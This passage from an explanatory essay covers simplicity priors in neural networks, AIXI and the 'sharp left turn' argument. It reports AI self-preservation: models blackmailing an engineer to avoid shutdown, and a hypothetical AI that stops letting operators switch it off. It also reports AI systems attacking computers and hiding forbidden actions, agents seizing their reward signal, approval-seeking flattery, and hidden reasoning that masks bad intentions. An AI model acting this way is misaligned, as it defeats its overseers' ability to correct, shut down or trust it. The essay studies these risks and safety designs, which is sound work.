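Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for such a preference in networks with random weights. They studied Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to a list of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such lists. Simple functions came up far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely, in which case a random network would almost never compute one. The probability of a function was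 roughly proportional to $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ estimates the function's complexity by how much a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated phrases, can shorten its list of answers.

Only some networks have this preference. Mingard and colleagues prove that it disappears completely in the limit of chaotic networks, where tiny changes to the input scramble the output. The choice of compressor seems to matter less. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports similar results with other measures of complexity, such as the number of operations in a short logical formula.

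Lempel–Ziv complexity is nevertheless a weak substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can generate the binary digits of π, but the digits repeat phrases only about as often as coin flips do, so their Lempel–Ziv complexity is close to that of a random sequence.

A theorem by Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, connects networks instead to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations, or gates. Jacot studies ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and defines a measure of the size of their weights. Among the networks that fit the data, the one with the smallest value of this measure corresponds to a circuit whose number of gates is at most the square of the minimum, so a task that needs 1,000 gates might get a million. The theorem applies to functions that are hard to approximate, where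 reducing the error to a tenth takes more than a hundred times as many gates. Ebtekar and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the usual training methods make Jacot's measure small.

Small circuits also differ from short programs. A program that repeats one step a million times can be short, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition. A preference for small circuits is therefore closer to a speed prior, which penalizes long computations, than to Solomonoff's prior. That preference may suit a learner with limited computing power better than Solomonoff's prior would.

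### Whether every learner would count as an approximation

Several papers, including Wan and Mei's *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), describe language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. Sterkenburg doubts that it means anything to call a language model an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

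His reason, as before, is that a suitable choice of machine and limits makes any computable predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, cannot learn even to alternate 0 and 1. But we can design a universal machine on which Laplace's rule has a one-bit code and every other predictor has a code of more than 100 bits. If we approximate Solomonoff induction on this machine by including only predictors with codes of up to 50 bits, the result is exactly Laplace's rule. Raising the limit turns this approximation step by step into full Solomonoff induction, so Laplace's rule is an early stage of it. The same construction works for a predictor that always bets against the pattern so far.

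Sterkenburg makes the same objection to linking Mingard and colleagues' result with Solomonoff induction. He finds it interesting that random networks resemble a popular compressor, but he doubts that it helps to call that compressor a stand-in for the universal prior, because every predictor favours simplicity in some language. He would rather ask which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

The construction works only because it chooses the machine after looking at the predictor. If researchers choose an ordinary machine and the limits on its programs first, the claim can turn out to be false. There is also a way to measure it, based on an identity that Li and Teng use. A predictor's average log loss on samples from a prior equals a fixed minimum plus the predictor's distance from that prior:

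$$\text{average loss of } \rho = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

Here $\xi$ is the prior, $\rho$ is the predictor, $H$ is the minimum average loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the predictor's distance from the prior in bits. If one network's average loss is 100 bits per sequence and another's is 90, the second is exactly 10 bits closer to the chosen prior, even if nobody can compute the minimum. On an ordinary machine, Laplace's rule would be farther from the prior than any network that had learned to recognise alternation and other common patterns.

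By this standard, the experiments support different claims. Grau-Moya and colleagues' test with context trees meets it fully, because the right answer was fixed in advance and the largest networks reached it. However, context trees are far from universal. Their test with random programs also fixed the machine in advance. It shows that larger networks get closer to that machine's prior, but not how far from it they remain. Mingard and colleagues chose a specific measure of complexity, and their result could have come out differently, as it does for chaotic networks. It supports a claim about Lempel–Ziv complexity and small functions.

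Cowsik and colleagues' self-play experiment showed that practice on computable patterns in general helps with natural data. It did not measure how close the learner came to any universal prior. The experiment began with a fixed machine, but the generator then changed the probabilities of the machine's programs, which by Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem amounts to changing the machine. Data from the fixed prior led to worse predictions of real-world data. Delétang and colleagues' compression results do not specify a machine, so they are evidence that language models are broad predictors, but little evidence about Solomonoff induction in particular.

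The fixed machine is still a choice, and a critic may ask why success on that one should count. A network that did well on several ordinary machines, designed by people with different aims, would be more convincing. Even that would support only the modest claim that large networks can learn to weigh many computable explanations roughly as a limited version of the ideal would. Sterkenburg could accept this claim and still insist that the useful work is to find out where the approximation fails.

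### Predicting well and choosing well

All these results concern prediction. AIXI also maximizes expected reward, and a network could approximate Solomonoff induction very closely without maximizing reward. Suppose that 70% of the players in a collection of chess games blunder in a certain position. The best predictor gives the blunder a probability of 70%, so if it is used to choose moves by taking the most likely one, it will blunder too.

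Adding a planner does not automatically solve the problem, because accurate predictions about other people's actions can be misleading about one's own. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 50 severely ill patients, of whom 30 survive, though only 20 would have survived without it. Another 50 patients are mildly ill and get no drug, and 45 of them survive. If the records omit how ill each patient was, a perfect predictor will predict 60% survival with the drug and 90% without it. Both figures are correct for this doctor's patients. But a planner that treated them as the effects of its own choices would withhold the drug from everyone, and only 65 of the 100 patients would survive instead of 75. Genewein and colleagues mention that watching others may not provide the causal information needed for decisions. An agent that tries both options itself, as AIXI may do, can find out what the drug does.

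After pretraining a model to predict, developers often train it with rewards and connect it to programs that let it plan and act. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely such additions match AIXI's recipe, and whether models trained on rewards learn to make decisions in AIXI's sense. The evidence would have to come from the choices models make. For example, an agent that maximizes expected total reward should be more willing to test an unfamiliar lever when it has many steps left than when it has few. The experiments on log loss, random weights and compression did not measure such choices.

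## Whether a short core would carry abilities further than trained values

If training can produce something that reasons like AIXI, it matters what that system would pursue. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. One was that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the values its developers trained into it. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The same year his colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, gave the argument a fuller form, and called the moment when abilities and values come apart a "sharp left turn". Put together, the argument has four premises:

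1. Good reasoning has a simple common structure. Forming accurate beliefs and finding actions that work require much the same methods in every field.
2. Training finds this structure, because many different tasks reward the same methods and every wrong prediction pushes the system towards better ones.
3. Once a system has it, the structure works in new domains at once, without special training for each.
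4. Human values have no such structure for training to find, so training fixes them less reliably, and they may fail in situations it did not cover.

The main evidence is human evolution. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although natural selection never rewarded anyone for doing astrophysics. Selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people eat for pleasure and use contraception. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

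He also imagines a company that uses many games and simulations to train an AI to avoid wishful thinking and to let operators switch it off. Both lessons seem to succeed. Then the AI becomes able to work in fields far from its training. It still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it no longer lets operators switch it off, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. *AGI Ruin* compares the second lesson to teaching a system with good arithmetic that 222 + 222 is 555.

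### What AIXI adds to the argument

AIXI is the clearest example of the separation that Soares describes. Its equation is the same for every goal, and the reward comes from outside, so a goal can be any length. Soares likewise describes an AI's goal as a "free parameter" of good reasoning.

Solomonoff's theory also helps to explain why data might correct beliefs better than goals. Suppose that "help the user" and "win the user's approval" lead to the same actions throughout training, and that the first takes ten more bits to describe. A learner that favours short descriptions will prefer the second by about a thousand to one, and more data of the same kind will never change that ratio. The same is true of two beliefs that make the same predictions, but once their predictions differ, the system sees what happens and the wrong belief loses its weight. If the two goals later call for different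 actions, the system sees the results of its action, but they don't show which goal its developers meant, and only a person can supply that information. *AGI Ruin* makes the same contrast by saying that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs.

The theory supports the argument less than this suggests. AIXI learns only from the actions it takes, and a dogmatic prior can stop it from ever trying actions it has false beliefs about, so its abilities can also fail in a new domain. AIXI doesn't support the fourth premise either, because its designer specifies that it maximizes the reward signal, and it never acquires values through training. The equation shows that a capable agent could have almost any goal, but training could still be a good way to instil a particular one.

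### Would training find a simple core?

Even if a short definition of good reasoning exists, training may not lead to it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm. Training searches among networks that can run on real hardware, and AIXI is not one of them. The first working version of an ability that a limited search finds may be very different from the ability's shortest definition.

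*AGI Ruin* makes almost the same point about values. It says people do not pursue reproduction above all else because a limited search finds other solutions first. But a limited search could also find a large collection of special methods before it finds a general reasoner. The claim that abilities would carry further than values therefore needs a reason why the search would find the general reasoner but miss the goal being trained for.

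Soares's reason is that general reasoning is an "attractor well". Each improvement makes a system better at many tasks at once, so training keeps pushing it towards general reasoning wherever it starts, and even natural selection produced general reasoning without foresight. He sees no comparable force pulling the system's goals towards those its developers prefer. His argument is plausible for a system that faces enough varied tasks. The sudden switch to a short rule in Finzi and colleagues' experiment with cellular automata is a small example, though they thought it would be unusual with natural data.

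Soares also expects abilities to rise suddenly, because human evolution produced a sharp break that left humans far ahead of other animals in measures such as flying speed and cargo capacity. A common objection is that people overtook other animals simply because they invented culture, and that nothing arising within our existing culture could gain the same advantage over us. Soares mentions this objection but chooses not to argue the point further. The dates in *AGI Ruin* give it some force. By the paper's rough figures, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and modern technology came much later. If people's brains changed little in that time, general intelligence did not make them capable in every domain at once, because they also needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. An AI might gather such knowledge much faster, but AIXI's short definition does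 not support that claim about speed.

### Predictors without a goal

The argument also assumes that the trained system has a goal, but a network that only predicts text need not have one. It can predict perfectly what a cautious character or a murderer would say next without having a goal. Such a system is not optimizing for anything in the world, so the free parameter is not set to the wrong value.

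*AGI Ruin* contains two replies to this objection. The first is that text reveals only part of human thought, so a network powerful enough to imitate people from their words alone would have to contain something that infers how people think, and would no longer be merely imitating them. The second is that nobody can demonstrate the tasks that matter most. If no human has designed a certain machine, a system that designs one must be finding actions that lead to that result. The first reply is speculative. The second is stronger, but it applies only to systems that people build or train to get results. Developers do train language models with rewards after pretraining, so the objection applies better to pretraining than to the finished model.

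### Values for a system that already understands people

Another objection is that a system that predicts people well already has most of the information in human values. Those values might take millions of bits to write out from scratch, but training only has to pick out the right part of what the system has learned, which might take no more than a few dozen bits.

Soares would accept part of this. He thinks it is hopeless to write down the nature of goodness by hand, but that one could specify a process for working out what people value. He considers it harder to aim an AI at anything in particular than to decide where to aim it. He also distinguishes understanding from motivation. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of reproduction.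 Similarly, a model that answers moral questions well can identify what people approve of, but this may not guide its actions.

*AGI Ruin* adds that the wrong targets are just as easy to pick out. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so "what raters will approve of" fits their ratings better than "what is good for them". Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and prefer a flattering falsehood in 20 cases. If each exception takes five bits to explain, the intended goal needs 100 extra bits to fit the ratings, so the approval goal would be favoured even if the intended goal's description were 30 bits shorter. More ratings with the same flaws would widen the gap, while ratings without those flaws would close it.

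This weakens the fourth premise. Length alone is no longer a reason to expect that training will fail to instil human values, and the remaining question is which of several nearby goals training selects. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes reviews the case that abilities generalize further than alignment (the match between an AI's goals and what people intend) and the case that alignment generalizes further. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision the AI has, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters because supervisors can keep supplying information about goals that an AI acting alone would never receive.

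### How far alignment training carries over

Recent experiments test the fourth premise more directly. Anthropic had found that language models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and counted how often they misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

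| Additional training | Text used, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The last row is the most important. In its data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself has to decide and act. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on near copies of the test did not improve results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training before its release, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in very different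 situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The explanations in the data mattered more than the choices. In one step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few if any of which resembled the test. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on tasks designed to make the model harmless.

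The experiments are also relevant to the idea of a predictor without a goal. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AIs often go. If so, these failures came more from the character the model was playing than from a goal that went beyond its training.

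A second study found similar generalization for other faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the study did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Soares would expect trouble.

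*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions real incidents of AI systems attacking people's computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models, which makes bad intentions harder to detect.

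These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues got narrow results from the obvious method. They got broad ones only after trying many kinds of data and checking them against tests unlike the training. Alignment training therefore does not reliably carry over to quite different situations, but it can, which counts against any claim that values contain nothing general for a model to learn.

These studies don't settle whether abilities carry further than values, because they measured only one of the two. Narrow training also produces narrow skills. A direct test would teach a model a skill and a value in the same situations, then measure how well each survives in the same new ones. If the skill kept 90% of its effect and the value kept 30%, that would support Soares, and the reverse would count against him.

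Soares also said in advance that good behaviour before the sharp left turn would not reassure him. If encouraging test results are 80% likely under his view and 95% likely under the opposing view, seeing them should change the odds between the views by a factor of only 1.2. His position is consistent, but it also means that his view gains little support from matching what we see now. He named some things that might change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify those levels, so it is hard to say whether systems that prove new theorems have already passed one.

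Some people who think well of today's models share his worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

### Safety results for AIXI-like agents

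Some researchers design safer agents by starting from AIXI. They can prove theorems about such agents before anyone builds them, but a theorem applies to a trained system only if the system has the properties that the proof uses.

A common warning is that a capable reward maximizer will seize control of its reward signal. According to *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), AIXI would eventually do this and therefore cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. The paper presents a different agent, whose setup includes a physical "box", that people can reliably direct, in the limit, to solve tasks at least as well as humans. The warning applies to a trained network to the extent that the network maximizes reward, which is an open question. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

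A newer design makes the agent averse to new schemes. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) start with an agent like AIXI whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, and extend its prior to include a much worse reward, $-L$, which never occurs. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects that a new scheme could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

Suppose that $L = 999$ and the agent expects an average of 0.9 per step. If a new scheme has a probability $p$ of leading to the worst reward for ever, it is worth at most

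$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 999 = 1 - 1000p$$

so the agent declines it whenever $p$ is above one in 10,000. Whenever the agent's best available plan is worth −1 or less, which is certain if $p$ reaches one in 500, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. The mentor can be a person or another AI. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from their strategies.

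The universal prior leads the agent to assign a noticeable probability of disaster to new events. For any event, the prior includes a world that behaves normally until the event first happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Until then, this world fits the evidence as well as the ordinary one, and it has less weight only because its program must also describe the event. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of world in their dogmatic prior, which stops AIXI from ever trying a better lever. Ebtekar and Cohen use this weakness to make the agent safer.

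They prove that the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause an event $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. If the mentors never cause a certain catastrophe, neither will the agent. Nobody has to write down human values, but the catastrophe needs a fairly short description. Each additional bit doubles the required $L$, and 20 bits already require an $L$ of at least a million, before allowing for the constant.

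A larger $L$ also makes the agent more dependent on its mentors. The paper's limit on the number of steps the agent hands over to them out of caution is proportional to $L$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a discount of 1% per step and a true environment with a 100-bit description, the limit is about seven million steps on average. Raising $L$ to a million raises it to about seven billion. In the long run, the share of steps the agent hands over falls toward zero, and the agent nearly always does about as well as the best mentor or better.

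The agent treats good and bad surprises alike. If curing a disease required something no mentor could do, the agent might be unable to do it either. The agent's caution about a simple event also fades once the event is familiar. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required size, the agent's own planning cannot cause the event until it has already happened at least 36 times.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is incomputable, but they suggest that if neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction, developers might be able to adapt existing training methods to build something similar. Developers could try the agent's general strategy of handing over control in unfamiliar situations, but its guarantee is much harder to transfer. The guarantee depends on the agent assigning the right small probabilities to disasters it has never seen, and Li and Teng's theorem allows a network to be excellent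 on average but badly wrong in such rare cases. Developers would have to test the network's caution directly in situations unlike its training, as Kutasov and colleagues did for trained values.

*AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent partly meets this goal with only a few additions to AIXI's definition, since a mentor who takes over can shut it down. But the agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, and it might build a successor without the same constraints. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.
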